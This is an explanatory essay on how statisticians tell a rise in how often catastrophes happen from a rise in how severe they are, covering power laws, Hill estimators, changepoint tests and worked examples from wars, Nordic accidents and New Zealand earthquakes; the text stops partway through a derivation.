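# Telling a change in how often catastrophes happen from a change in how severe they are

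## What is the difference between more catastrophes and worse catastrophes?

Catastrophe risk is the risk of rare events that do great harm, such as wars, earthquakes, epidemics, industrial accidents and large breaches of computer systems. Insurers, seismologists and conflict researchers describe it by frequency, the number of events per year, and severity, how much harm one event does. Severity can be measured in deaths, money or stolen records.

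The danger of a very large event can grow because catastrophes become more frequent or because they become more severe. If events become more common while the mix of small and large stays the same, anyone who counts them will eventually notice. If the count holds steady while a larger share of events grow very large, someone watching only the count would miss the change, possibly for decades. Extremes may also become rarer and larger at once, as Chakraborty and Zhang point out in *Modeling the Frequency and Magnitude of Extreme Events*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports early signs of this for AI, with incidents per unit of use apparently falling while the largest losses per incident appear to rise.

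### Events in time, each with a size

Telling a change in frequency from a change in severity requires a model with separate parameters for each. The usual choice is a marked point process. A point process is a random set of events in time, and a mark is an additional fact recorded about each event, here its severity. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) calls the sequence of dates without the marks the ground process.

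The simplest assumption about the dates is that they form a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate λ, the event rate. The expected number of events in T years is λT, and the chance of none is e^(−λT). Even at a constant rate, events are unevenly spaced and yearly counts vary. With λ = 10 a year, the yearly count has a standard deviation of about 3, so 7 events in one year and 13 in another are both ordinary.

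λ means little until someone fixes a minimum size, x_min, below which events do not count. Lower x_min and λ goes up with no change in the world. The standard list of interstate wars, for instance, starts at 1,000 battle deaths.

The simplest assumption about the marks is that each severity is an independent draw from one distribution, whatever the date. In the 1940s, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson applied a model of this kind to wars. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested it on the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, one every 1.91 years on average, and could reject neither a Poisson process for the dates nor Richardson's distribution for the sizes. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from the same structure for catastrophes caused by frontier AI. Their difficulty is mostly with the marks,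 because nobody can write down a distribution of losses without some idea of what could go wrong.

Financial data violate the independence assumption. Ross and Markwick (2026), in *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process*, show that large daily falls in the S&P 500 share index come in bursts, and that losses in some periods are both larger and more frequent. They replace the constant rate with one that jumps after each event and then decays. *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (2026) describes the same pattern in banks' losses from operational failures, where a model that assumes independence understates losses in the worst years. The independent model is still the natural baseline because it gives "more" and "worse" separate meanings.

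### Why power laws

Catastrophes have no typical severity in the way that people have a typical height. Most are near the minimum size, a few are thousands of times larger, and no size in between is typical. Town populations vary in a similar way. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman reports that the largest American town has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest, while the tallest adult man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest.

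A power-law distribution, also called a Pareto distribution, has this character. The share of events larger than x is

P(X > x) = (x/x_min)^(−α), for x above x_min.

The constant α is the tail exponent. Each tenfold increase in size divides the share of events at least that large by 10^α. With α = 1, one event in ten is at least ten times the minimum size, and one in a hundred is at least a hundred times the minimum. With α = 0.5, the share falls by a factor of only about three at each step, so a lower α means that a larger share of events are very large. For a given α, the factor is the same from 100 deaths to 1,000 as from 100,000 to a million, and Newman proves that no other distribution has this property.

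Clauset illustrates a power law by imagining that the heights of Americans followed one, with the real average of about 1.7 metres. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone measuring people one by one would record long runs of tiny heights, then a giant one that immediately changed the average.

When α is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite mean, so the average of the observed severities never settles down, however long the record. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect published estimates of α in this range: about 0.7 for some windstorm losses, 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents. Estimates for earthquake losses run from 0.6 to 1.5. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, call the infinite mean of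 epidemic deaths "apparent" because world population limits the death toll. But that limit is so far above the observed death tolls that the data look the same with or without it.

Besides the empirical fits there is a mathematical reason to expect something close to a power law. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem concerns the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold u. Under fairly mild conditions, and whatever the distribution looks like lower down, those excesses approach a single family as u rises, the generalized Pareto distribution:

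P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale of the excesses and ξ, the shape parameter, sets how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible size. The plain power law is the special case β = ξu. The extra parameter lets the curve bend just above the threshold, as real data often do, before it approaches a power law. The theorem doesn't determine ξ, so whether a given hazard has a heavy tail has to be judged from data. It also doesn't specify how high the threshold must be for the approximation to be good.

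A straight line on a chart is often weaker evidence for a power law than it appears. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested 24 data sets that researchers had taken for power laws and found 17 consistent with one. For wars and terrorist attacks, though, a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve) was also plausible, and with a hundred observations or fewer their goodness-of-fit test could not distinguish between the candidates. Two curves that are similar over the observed range can give very different probabilities for events ten times larger than any on record. I would treat the power law as a good working description within the range of the data and as an assumption beyond it.

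### Three ways to quote the same exponent

Papers report the heaviness of a tail in different ways, and the numbers are easy to confuse. Some authors quote the exponent of the probability density, the curve that a histogram approximates, instead of α, the exponent for the share of events larger than x. The density exponent is always α + 1, because adding up a density that falls as x^(−a) over everything above x gives a share that falls as x^(−(a−1)). Users of extreme value theory quote ξ, which is 1/α.

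| Severity | Source | Published figure | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths in interstate wars, 1823–2003 | Clauset | density exponent 1.53 | 0.53 |
| Deaths in terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 | Clauset and colleagues | density exponent 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Customers cut off in US blackouts, 1984–2002 | Clauset and colleagues | density exponent 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Deaths in epidemics since 429 BC | Cirillo and Taleb | ξ = 1.62 | 0.62 |

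The fitted tails imply that the average severity of wars and epidemics is infinite, but anyone who mistook 1.53 and 1.62 for values of α would conclude that it is finite.

### The exceedance rate, and three kinds of change

Frequency and severity meet in the exceedance rate, the expected number of events per year larger than a given size x. Start with all events above x_min, arriving at rate λ. Keep only those larger than x. Each event survives this sorting with probability (x/x_min)^(−α), independently of the rest, and a Poisson process that loses events at random in this way is still a Poisson process, with its rate reduced in proportion. So

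exceedance rate at x = λ(x/x_min)^(−α).

The reciprocal of the exceedance rate at a given size is the average wait between events at least that large, which engineers and insurers call the return period. Reinsurers, who insure insurance companies against their largest losses, use the same formula. Bagarry (2010) describes a Pareto scenario by α and the return period at one observed size, which together determine the frequency at any larger size. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the exceedance rate is a straight line whose height at the left end is λ and whose downward slope is α.

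A rate change alters λ but not the distribution of severities. If λ doubles, events of every size become twice as frequent, and the whole line moves up without changing slope.

A scale change multiplies all severities by the same factor c, as if every war or storm became c times as deadly. An event now exceeds x if it would previously have exceeded x/c. Putting x/c into the formula gives the old exceedance rate times c^α, which is the same factor at every size. With α = 1, doubling every death toll doubles every exceedance rate; with α = 0.5, death tolls must quadruple to have that effect. If the power law continues below x_min, some events that used to be too small to count now exceed it, and the record above x_min looks exactly as it would after a rate change. Inflation has this effect on insurance claims. *Alternative modelling and inference methods for claim size distributions* (2019)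 works through a case with prices rising 5 percent a year, in which claims above a fixed threshold keep the same α while their number grows. The two changes can be told apart only where the distribution has a bend or a true lower edge. If no event ever killed fewer than 100 people, doubling every toll would raise that minimum to 200 without changing the number of events.

A shape change alters α. If α falls to a lower value α′, the exceedance rate at x grows by the factor (x/x_min)^(α−α′). This factor is 1 at x_min, so the total number of events stays the same, but it grows without limit as x increases. A shape change can also affect only the upper tail, such as events above 10,000 deaths, and then even mid-sized events can't be used to detect it.

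A model's form determines which of these changes it can represent. Chakraborty and Zhang object that the conventional point-process form of extreme value theory derives the frequency and magnitude of extremes from the same parameters, so a trend in one forces a related trend in the other. They add a separate function of time for the frequency. Their motivating example is large earthquakes, where they find that higher magnitudes go with lower frequency.

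### Ten events a year

If a hazard produces 10 events a year that each kill more than 100 people, and α = 1.0, then one event in 1,000 kills more than 100,000 people, because that threshold is 1,000 times the minimum size. An event that large happens once every 100 years on average.

Suppose the world gets worse in one of two ways. Either λ doubles from 10 to 20 a year, or λ stays at 10 and α falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

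| Deaths above | λ = 10, α = 1.0 | λ = 20, α = 1.0 | λ = 10, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 a year | 20 a year | 10 a year |
| 1,000 | 1 a year | 2 a year | 1.26 a year |
| 10,000 | once in 10 years | once in 5 years | once in 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | once in 100 years | once in 50 years | once in 50 years |

Both changes double the rate of 100,000-death events, which raises the chance of seeing at least one in a century from 63 to 86 percent. But only the increase in frequency adds events to the record, and hardly anyone could overlook an extra hundred in a decade.

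Nor does the ordinary event give much away. The median severity of a power law is x_min × 2^(1/α), which is 200 deaths when α = 1.0 and about 216 when α = 0.9. In a decade one would expect about 12.6 events above 1,000 deaths where one used to expect 10, and chance alone moves a count of 10 up or down by about 3. (That is the root of the statistical trouble with severity: the events that carry the evidence are the ones that hardly ever happen.)

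I chose the numbers so that the two columns would match at 100,000 deaths, though the two changes have exactly the same effect at 102,400. Above that, lowering α is more dangerous than doubling λ. An event with more than 10 million deaths, which initially happens once in 10,000 years, happens once in 5,000 years if λ doubles and once in about 3,200 years if α falls to 0.9.

The average yearly death toll shows the same pattern, but it is infinite at these values of α unless deaths per event are capped. With a cap of 7.7 billion, the world population that Cirillo and Taleb use, the expected toll is about 19,000 deaths a year in the original case, 38,000 with twice as many events and 52,000 with the lower α. With the lower α, about 83 percent of the expected deaths come from events that kill more than 100,000 people. These happen once in 50 years, so a typical decade would contain none.

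### A real fit: accidents in Finland and Sweden

Reinsurers price contracts with this model. Leppisaari collected 139 accidents from 1910 to 2009 that killed at least four Finns or Swedes, leaving out deaths clearly related to war, for *Modeling catastrophic deaths using EVT with a microsimulation approach to reinsurance pricing* (2013). The largest entry is the 1994 sinking of the ferry *Estonia*, which killed 552 Swedes.

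The generalized Pareto distribution fitted badly when Leppisaari used every accident with more than three deaths. It fitted well with a threshold of 20 deaths, which only 23 accidents exceeded. Tests supported a constant Poisson rate and independent sizes. Under those assumptions, the likelihood, which measures how well given parameters account for the data, splits into one part that contains only λ and another that contains only ξ and β. Leppisaari could therefore estimate frequency and severity separately, and could use different records for each. The rate estimate used only Finnish accidents, 15 of which exceeded the threshold in a century, giving λ = 0.15 a year. The severity estimate used accidents from both countries, because the Finnish accidents alone gave a poor fit in the tail.

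The result was ξ = 0.938, which makes α about 1.07, close to the value in the example above. The estimated death toll of Finland's once-in-100-years accident is 170, with a 95 percent interval from 80 to 1,100. For the once-in-1,000-years accident, it is 1,400, with an interval from 260 to 110,000. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the tail. The interval for ξ corresponds to values of α between about 0.5 and 2.2, so a hundred years of accidents in two well-documented countries is not enough to tell whether the average severity is finite. A fall in α from 1.0 to 0.9 would be too small to detect with an interval this wide.

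The heaviness of the tail also affects how much money insurers must hold, and the effect depends on how regulators measure risk. The European Union's Solvency II rules use the loss that a year has a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding, which in Leppisaari's model is 320 deaths across the Finnish population. The Swiss test uses the average loss in the worst 1 percent of years, which is 2,600 deaths in the same model.

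## How is each kind of change tested for?

To test for a change, statisticians compare the likelihood of a record under a model with constant parameters and under one whose parameters change at some date. In the baseline model, with Poisson dates and independent severities, the likelihood splits into a factor for counts and a factor for sizes, as it did for Leppisaari's accidents. An analyst can therefore test for a change in frequency and a change in severity separately.

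### Why the likelihood splits

Suppose a record covers two periods of T₁ and T₂ years, with n₁ and n₂ events above x_min. The event rate is λ₁ in the first period and λ₂ in the second. Severities have a density f with tail exponent α₁ and then α₂, and within a period an event's size has nothing to do with when it happens. The likelihood of n Poisson events at particular dates in T years is λ^n e^(−λT). Each event also contributes the density of its own size, so the whole record has likelihood

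L = [λ₁^(n₁) e^(−λ₁T₁) × λ₂^(n₂) e^(−λ₂T₂)] × [product of f(x; α₁) over the first period × product of f(x; α₂) over the second].

The first bracket contains the rates and the counts but no sizes, and the second contains the sizes and the exponents but no rates or dates. The best estimates of the rates are therefore n₁/T₁ and n₂/T₂, whatever the sizes were. The first bracket is the same in a model with one α as in a model with two, so it cancels when the two models are compared.

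*A Nonparametric Mixture Modeling Framework for Extreme Value Analysis* (Wang, Rodríguez and Kottas) gives a more general version of this split, in which sizes can depend on dates. It separates the total number of events from the dates and sizes, but does not separate dates from sizes. The full split also requires that no parameter appear in both brackets, and the conventional extreme-value model criticised by Chakraborty and Zhang does not meet this condition.

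### An invented record

The following 18 events, in chronological order, each killed more than 100 people. Eight happened in one decade and ten in the next.

| First decade | Deaths (x) | ln(x/100) | Second decade | Deaths (x) | ln(x/100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 180 | 0.588 | Event 9 | 800 | 2.079 |
| Event 2 | 105 | 0.049 | Event 10 | 350 | 1.253 |
| Event 3 | 700 | 1.946 | Event 11 | 4,000 | 3.689 |
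| Event 4 | 130 | 0.262 | Event 12 | 110 | 0.095 |
| Event 5 | 330 | 1.194 | Event 13 | 500 | 1.609 |
| Event 6 | 115 | 0.140 | Event 14 | 200 | 0.693 |
| Event 7 | 230 | 0.833 | Event 15 | 20,000 | 5.298 |
| Event 8 | 150 | 0.405 | Event 16 | 140 | 0.336 |
| | | | Event 17 | 1,500 | 2.708 |
| | | | Event 18 | 250 | 0.916 |
| Total | | 5.42 | Total | | 18.68 |

The second decade looks much worse, with 27,850 deaths against 1,940, though it had only two more events.

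### Testing the count

If events occur at the same rate in two periods of lengths T₁ and T₂, each event falls in the second period with probability T₂/(T₁ + T₂), independently of the others. Given the total number of events, n₁ + n₂, the number in the second period therefore has a binomial distribution that doesn't depend on the unknown rate.

The two decades are equally long, so if the rate is constant, each event is equally likely to fall in either one. The probability that 10 or more of the 18 events fall in the second decade is then 0.41. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction gives 0.81. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the rate didn't change. The second decade would have needed at least 14 of the 18 events for the test to reject a constant rate at the usual 5 percent level.

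This result does not show that the rate was constant, because the 95 percent confidence interval for λ₂/λ₁ runs from 0.44 to 3.6. The record is consistent with a rate that more than halved or more than tripled. The test also assumes that events are independent. If one disaster tends to set off others, counts vary more than the binomial allows and the p-value is too small.

### Testing the sizes

For a power law, the logarithm of x/x_min has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, because the chance that it exceeds y is e^(−αy). The natural estimate of α is therefore one divided by the average logarithm. The Hill estimator applies this to the k largest observations, with the next largest as the threshold:

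1/α̂ = average of ln(X/u) over the k largest observations, where u is the (k+1)th largest.

In the invented record the threshold is known to be 100, so the estimate uses every event. The average is 5.42/8 = 0.677 in the first decade, which gives α̂ = 1.48, and 18.68/10 = 1.868 in the second, which gives α̂ = 0.54.

With real data, choosing k involves a trade-off, because a small k leaves few observations and a noisy estimate, while a large k includes ordinary events that may not follow the power law. *Change-Point Testing and Estimation for Risk Measures in Time Series* (Fan, Glynn and Pelger, 2018) reports that recommendations in published changepoint work range from the top 5 percent of observations to the top 20 percent, and that the choice strongly affects the result. Analysts often plot α̂ against k and look for a flat stretch. Chen and Wang warn that the method can mislead when the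 tail is not close to a power law, and that it is sensitive to dependence between successive observations.

The exponential distribution also gives an exact test for two periods. The sum of n such logarithms, multiplied by 2α, has a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, whatever α is. If α is the same in both periods, it cancels when the second period's average is divided by the first's, and the ratio follows an F distribution with 2n₂ and 2n₁ degrees of freedom. The test doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation, which matters when a record has only eight events.

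The ratio is 1.868/0.677 = 2.76, with 20 and 16 degrees of freedom. The two-sided p-value is 0.044, so the test narrowly rejects a constant exponent. The 95 percent interval for α₁/α₂ runs from 1.03 to 7.0, so the exponent may have barely changed or may have fallen by a factor of seven. The result depends heavily on event 15. If it had killed 2,000 people instead of 20,000, the p-value would have been 0.078.

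For larger samples, the test can treat the Hill estimates as normally distributed, as *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes under General Conditions* (2026) does alongside a more robust test. In this record, the difference between the two averages divided by its estimated standard error is 1.87, which gives a p-value of 0.06. The difference is therefore not significant at the 5 percent level under this approximation, although it is under the exact test.

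The F test assumes that sizes above x_min follow a power law. If they follow some other curve, the averages no longer have the distribution that the test requires. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test avoids that assumption. It compares the share of events in each period that are no larger than a given size, and takes the widest gap across all sizes. Here the gap is widest at 330 deaths, where the shares are 7 out of 8 and 4 out of 10, a difference of 0.475. Of the 43,758 ways to divide 18 ranked events into groups of eight and ten, 8,912 produce a gap at least that wide, so the p-value is 0.20.

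So only the test with the stronger assumption detects a change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the ranking of the sizes, so the gap would still be 0.475 if event 15 had killed two million people. The test is most sensitive to differences in the middle of the distribution, which makes it poor at detecting a change confined to the tail. But it does detect differences of any form, including a bend in the curve that the Hill estimator would summarise badly.

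When nothing has changed, the count test and the size test are independent, so running both at the 5 percent level gives an almost 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A careful analyst would therefore run each at the 2.5 percent level, where the F test's result is no longer significant.

### Order without dates

The size tests use the order of events but not the time between them, so they don't mistake a change in event rate for a change in severity. If α is constant, every severity in the list comes from the same distribution, however much time passed between events. If events become twice as frequent, the list grows twice as fast, but the severities still follow that distribution.

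Many familiar summaries mix changes in frequency with changes in severity. The largest of n power-law events typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α), so with α = 1, a decade with twice as many events has a largest disaster about twice as large, even if severity has not changed. Total deaths per decade and the number of events above 10,000 deaths per decade also depend on both frequency and severity, while the share of events above 10,000 deaths depends only on severity.

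Working in order of occurrence also helps with old records, where historians may know which of two epidemics came first without knowing the year of either. However, the test then gives the location of a change as a position in the list, such as "after event 8", which someone has to convert to a date. The event rate also still determines how many severities there are to compare, and so how easily a test can find a change. If the rate affects which events enter the list, working in order no longer protects the test from changes in the rate.

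### Searching for the date

So far the boundary between the decades has been fixed in advance. An analyst who tries every possible boundary and reports the one with the largest difference will find large differences even in records where nothing changed. Tests for a change at an unknown date correct for this by comparing the largest test statistic across all dates with how large that maximum would be by chance.

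*Test for tail index change in stationary time series* (Kim and Lee, 2009) uses cumulative sums, adding up the logarithms in order and subtracting the straight line that the total would follow if each event contributed equally. The difference fluctuates around zero if α is constant. If later events have a heavier tail, it falls and then rises again, and its lowest point marks the likely date of the change.

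In the invented record, the average logarithm is 24.10/18 = 1.339. After event 8 the running total is 5.42, while the straight line has reached 10.71. This gap of 5.29 is the widest in the record, so the method correctly places the change after event 8. Dividing the gap by √18 × 1.339 = 5.68, the scaling for a list in which every event exceeds the threshold, gives 0.93, well below the 5 percent critical value of 1.35. The test therefore gives no significant evidence of a change in severity when the date is not known in advance.

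Kim and Lee also have a version that marks the k largest observations, ignores their magnitudes, and checks whether they are spread evenly through the record. It was the more reliable of the two in their simulations, with a false-positive rate that was usually 3 to 5 percent. They recommend a k of 50 to 100 for 1,000 observations.

The test often misses a change to a heavier tail early in the record. Suppose the change comes after a quarter of the observations, and all k of the largest fall in the remaining three quarters. The statistic at the changepoint is then √k × 0.25, which is only 1.12 for k = 20. Kim and Lee found a rejection rate of 15 percent in such a case, even though α had fallen from 3 to 1. When the same fall came three quarters of the way through, the rate was 97 percent.

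A test for a change in the tail exponent α can reject even when α has not changed. Kim and Lee prove that, with enough data, both of their statistics also reject when later observations are larger by a constant factor, because more of them then exceed the same threshold. Fan and colleagues criticise tests of the tail exponent for missing such changes of scale, which don't affect α, but Kim and Lee's test can detect them.

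Fan and colleagues instead propose monitoring expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a chosen percentile. It responds to changes in scale and shape without assuming a power law. However, their theory requires losses to have a finite variance, which for a power law means α above 2. Estimates of α for wars, epidemics, terrorist attacks and blackouts are all below 2.

### Likelihood-ratio tests

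Dierckx and Teugels (2008), in *Change Point Analysis of Extreme Values*, use likelihoods to search for the date of the change. They first check on a chart that the tail resembles a power law, then choose the threshold that minimises the estimated error of the Hill estimator. Next they split the record at each possible point, fit a separate exponent to each side, and compute how much the likelihood improves over a single exponent. They require at least (ln k)^(3/2) extremes on each side, because an estimate from two or three events could take almost any value.

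For exponential logarithms, the improvement at a split after event m is

2[n ln(A) − m ln(A₁) − (n − m) ln(A₂)],

where A is the overall average and A₁ and A₂ are the averages before and after. The test statistic is the square root of the largest improvement. With 18 events, five must remain on each side, and the largest improvement again comes after event 8: 2[18 ln(1.339) − 8 ln(0.677) − 10 ln(1.868)] = 4.24, whose square root is 2.06. For a date chosen in advance the critical value would be 1.96. A search raises it, to 3.14 in one of Dierckx and Teugels's examples with 224 extremes. A record of 18 events would need a somewhat lower value, but 2.06 leaves almost no room.

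That example was the Malaysian stock index from 1995 to 1998. The statistic was 5.8, and the estimated date of the change was 1 August 1997, just after the start of the Asian financial crisis. But the test assumes that observations are independent, and large market moves come in clusters. When Dierckx and Teugels kept only the largest move from each of 76 clusters, the power-law test no longer detected a change. A second version, which fits the generalized Pareto distribution and tests for a change in scale or shape, still detected one, with an estimated date of 28 July. The crisis clearly changed the market, but the evidence that it changed the tail exponent came partly from treating clustered moves as independent.

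Both tests rejected a constant distribution when run on a sequence with a known break, consisting of 6,458 shallow earthquakes from subduction zones (α about 0.7) followed by 1,664 from mid-ocean ridges (α about 1.1). The generalized Pareto version placed the break at event 6,391, which is 67 events too early. The power-law version placed it at event 6,957, which is 499 too late, so the estimated position can be well off even with thousands of events.

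A change can also be gradual. Dierckx (2011), in *Trends and change points in the tail behaviour*, modelled 1/α as a straight line in time and fitted it to 62 large disaster losses listed by the reinsurer Swiss Re, from 1970 to the start of 2009. The fitted 1/α rose by 0.137 every five years, a statistically significant trend. The line implies an α of about 0.94 by 2009, but it also implies 1/α = 0.001 in 1970, a tail with practically no extreme losses, which is hard to believe of natural disasters. The losses were adjusted for inflation but not for growth in the amount of property at risk. The trend is better evidence that the largest losses grew than that the exponent followed the fitted line.

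### A constant exponent when the frequency of extremes varies

A test of α should ideally remain valid when everything else changes. *Statistics of heteroscedastic extremes* (Einmahl, de Haan and Zhou, 2016) presents one for records in which extremes are more frequent at some times than at others. In its model, the chance of exceeding a high threshold at time s is a tail probability shared by all times, multiplied by a factor c(s), and α is constant. A higher c(s) can reflect more events or larger ones, because a change of scale multiplies every exceedance rate by the same factor.

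The procedure sets one threshold for the whole record. The timing of the exceedances gives an estimate of c(s), and their sizes give a Hill estimate of α. Einmahl and colleagues prove that the two estimates are independent in large samples, so counts and sizes can still be analysed separately even when the frequency of extremes drifts in an unknown way.

To test whether α is constant, they cut the record into blocks that contain equal numbers of exceedances, however many years each block takes. They compute the Hill estimate of 1/α in every block and average the squared relative deviations from the overall estimate. Multiplied by the number of exceedances, this average has approximately a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are blocks. Two blocks of nine events in the invented record have averages of 0.833 and 1.844, against 1.339 overall. The statistic is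 18 × 0.143 = 2.57, below the critical value of 3.84, and the p-value is about 0.11. (The theory is for much longer records, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.)

The method assumes independent observations, but *Statistics for Heteroscedastic Time Series Extremes* (2022) extends the model to dependent data. *Censored Heteroscedastic Extremes* (2026) deals with incomplete records, in which some sizes are censored, meaning they are known only to exceed a certain value. It shows that the observed frequency of extremes is then the true frequency multiplied by an effect of the censoring, and that data on the extremes alone are not enough to separate the two.

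How much the choice of test matters is clear from the S&P 500, on which researchers have tried several.

| Source | Data | Constant tail exponent? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Daily returns, 1988–2007 | Not rejected (p = 0.98 and 0.76) |
| Zhou | Daily returns, 1988–2012 | Strongly rejected |
| de Haan and Zhou | Daily losses, 1988–2012 | Not rejected |
| de Haan and Zhou | Daily losses, 1963–2012 | Rejected |
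| Li and Peng | Daily losses, 1990–2026 | Not rejected (p = 0.22) |
| Li and Peng | The same losses after adjustment for volatility | Rejected (p at most 0.02) |

The first two results come from Zhou (2016), in a lecture also titled *Statistics of heteroscedastic extremes*. For 1988–2007, the frequency of extremes clearly varied but the exponent showed no sign of varying, which is the situation the method was designed for. When the years of the financial crisis were added, the test rejected a constant exponent. But de Haan and Zhou (2020), in *Trends in Extreme Value Indices*, found no significant change in the exponent over the same longer period, using a test that averages local Hill estimates. They point out that earlier tests, including the one Zhou had used, assume more than a constant exponent, so a test can reject because one of the other assumptions is false.

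Li and Peng (2026), in *Time-Varying Tails*, allow for both clustering and changes of scale. In the raw losses, clustering leaves so little independent information that only a very strong change would be detectable. When they divided each loss by that day's estimated volatility, they found a change in the exponent. This result concerns the size of losses relative to recent conditions, not their absolute size. They also show that an informal method, plotting the Hill estimate in a moving 500-day window, can badly overstate how much the exponent varies. In that plot 1/α ranges from 0.24 to 0.78, while their own estimate stays between 0.22 and 0.42.

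A single rejection in a list of a hundred disasters is weak evidence that α has changed, since even results from 9,000 trading days can disagree this much.

### Lu's model: rate and severity together

The tests above examine one kind of change at a time. *A Bayesian multiple changepoint model for marked poisson processes* (Lu, 2018) searches for both in one model. In it, m changepoints at unknown dates divide the record into m + 1 segments, and each segment i has its own event rate λᵢ and its own distribution fᵢ of marks, which here are severities. A change in rate alone appears as two neighbouring segments with different λ and similar f, and a change in severity alone appears as the reverse. At some dates both may change.

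Lu treats the current segment as the hidden state of a random process that starts in state 1 and can only move forward, leaving state i at rate qᵢ. If Δt is the waiting time before an event and y is its mark, the event contributes the matrix

e^((Q−Λ)Δt) Λ Υ(y)

to the likelihood. Q contains the rates of moving between states, Λ has the event rates on its diagonal, and Υ(y) has the density of y in each state on its diagonal. The exponential term gives the probability of getting through the waiting time without an event, allowing for a possible change of state on the way. The likelihood of the record is the product of these matrices over all events, starting in the first state.

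The analysis is Bayesian. It combines a prior distribution for the parameters with the data to give a posterior distribution over their plausible values. Lu samples from the posterior by alternating between two steps. The first draws all the changepoint dates given the current parameters. The second draws new parameters given those dates, and it treats counts and sizes separately. In a segment with N events, the draw of λ depends only on N and the segment's length, apart from the prior. Lu uses exponential marks with parameter ρ, so the draw of ρ depends only on N and the sum of the marks, again apart from the prior. Ignoring the prior's influence, the estimates are N/length for λ and N/sum for ρ. When the marks are logarithms of size above a threshold, the estimate of ρ is the Hill estimator.

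More changepoints always allow a closer fit, so Lu chooses their number with a penalised likelihood:

ln L − (sum of the logarithms of the segment lengths) + (1 − m) ln T,

where T is the length of the whole record. The model with the highest value wins.

Three simulations tested this, each with three true changepoints. In the first, the rate and the marks both changed at every changepoint, and each segment had 50 events. The criterion selected only two changepoints. In the second, with nearly the same parameters but 150 events per segment, it found all three. The third also had 150 events per segment, but the rate and the marks both changed at the first changepoint, only the rate at the second, and only the marks at the third. The criterion again selected three changepoints, though Lu reports that they were harder to locate. When only the rate or only the marks change, the data provide less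 evidence for the date of the change, and the model still has to estimate both parameters again for the new segment.

### Deep earthquakes in New Zealand

Lu applied the model to earthquakes in and near New Zealand between 1965 and 2013 that were deeper than 50 kilometres and above magnitude 5. Deep earthquakes rarely have the long series of aftershocks that follow shallow ones, so it is more reasonable to model them as a Poisson process. Magnitude is logarithmic and has a roughly exponential distribution above a threshold, so the energy released roughly follows a power law. Seismologists describe the slope by the b-value, where each additional unit of magnitude divides the number of earthquakes by 10^b. A lower b, like a lower α, means a larger share of big events.

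Among models with one to six changepoints, the criterion chose one, at about 1987.

| | Before 1987 | After 1987 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes above magnitude 5 per year | 9 | about 12 | 1.3 |
| Parameter ρ of the magnitudes | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| b-value (ρ divided by ln 10) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Share above magnitude 6 (e^(−ρ)) | 4.1% | 9.1% | 2.2 |
| Earthquakes above magnitude 6 per year | 0.37 | 1.09 | 3.0 |

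Lu reports the rate before 1987, both values of ρ and the final figure of 1.09 a year; the other entries follow from these. (Lu gives the earlier b-value as about 1.3, but 3.2/ln 10 is 1.39.) The number of earthquakes rose by a third, while the number of large ones tripled, mostly because of the change in severity. Extrapolating the same parameters to magnitude 7 gives one earthquake about every 10 years instead of every 67.

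The two rates imply roughly 200 earthquakes before the change and 320 after it. With those numbers, the rise in the rate and the fall in ρ are each about 3.2 standard errors from zero. That would be convincing if the date of the change had been named in advance, but for a date found by searching it is close to the critical values of 3.14 and 3.27 that Dierckx and Teugels use, so either change alone would be borderline. The evidence for the joint model is stronger because both changes happen at the same time.

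The posterior distribution for the date is wide, and Lu notes that the change may have been gradual, which a model with abrupt steps can't represent. Lu suggests that faster convergence of the tectonic plates could be the cause but does not test this.

Another possibility is a change in measurement. Lu checks that the catalogue is complete above magnitude 5, but not that magnitudes were calculated in the same way throughout. A small shift could explain the higher count, since adding 0.09 to every magnitude before 1987 would have lifted a third more earthquakes over the threshold. It would not have altered b, because a constant shift in magnitude multiplies every earthquake's size by the same factor. A new method could have produced the fall in b only by stretching the magnitude scale, so that an earthquake formerly rated 6.0 came out at 6.3 while one rated 5.0 stayed the same.

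## Why does a change in severity take so many more events to detect?

With the same number of events, an analyst can estimate the event rate λ and the tail exponent α equally well. But to double the risk of a very large catastrophe, λ has to double, while α may need to fall by only a tenth, and a smaller change takes more events to detect. A few years of data are usually enough to detect the doubling of λ, but the fall in α can go unnoticed for more than a century.

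### What each event contributes

A more common explanation, that only the largest events carry information about the shape of a distribution, is about right for average severity but less so for α. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that when tails are very heavy, "all deviations become informationally sterile except for the large ones". *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) notes that with α = 1.13, an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 draws from a bell curve. α is much easier to estimate, and Taleb's book itself recommends estimating it first and calculating the average from it.

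If a power law holds from x_min upward, the log-likelihoods of the two parameters have the same form. For n events in T years, with S the sum of ln(x/x_min) over all events, they are

n ln λ − λT  and  n ln α − αS,

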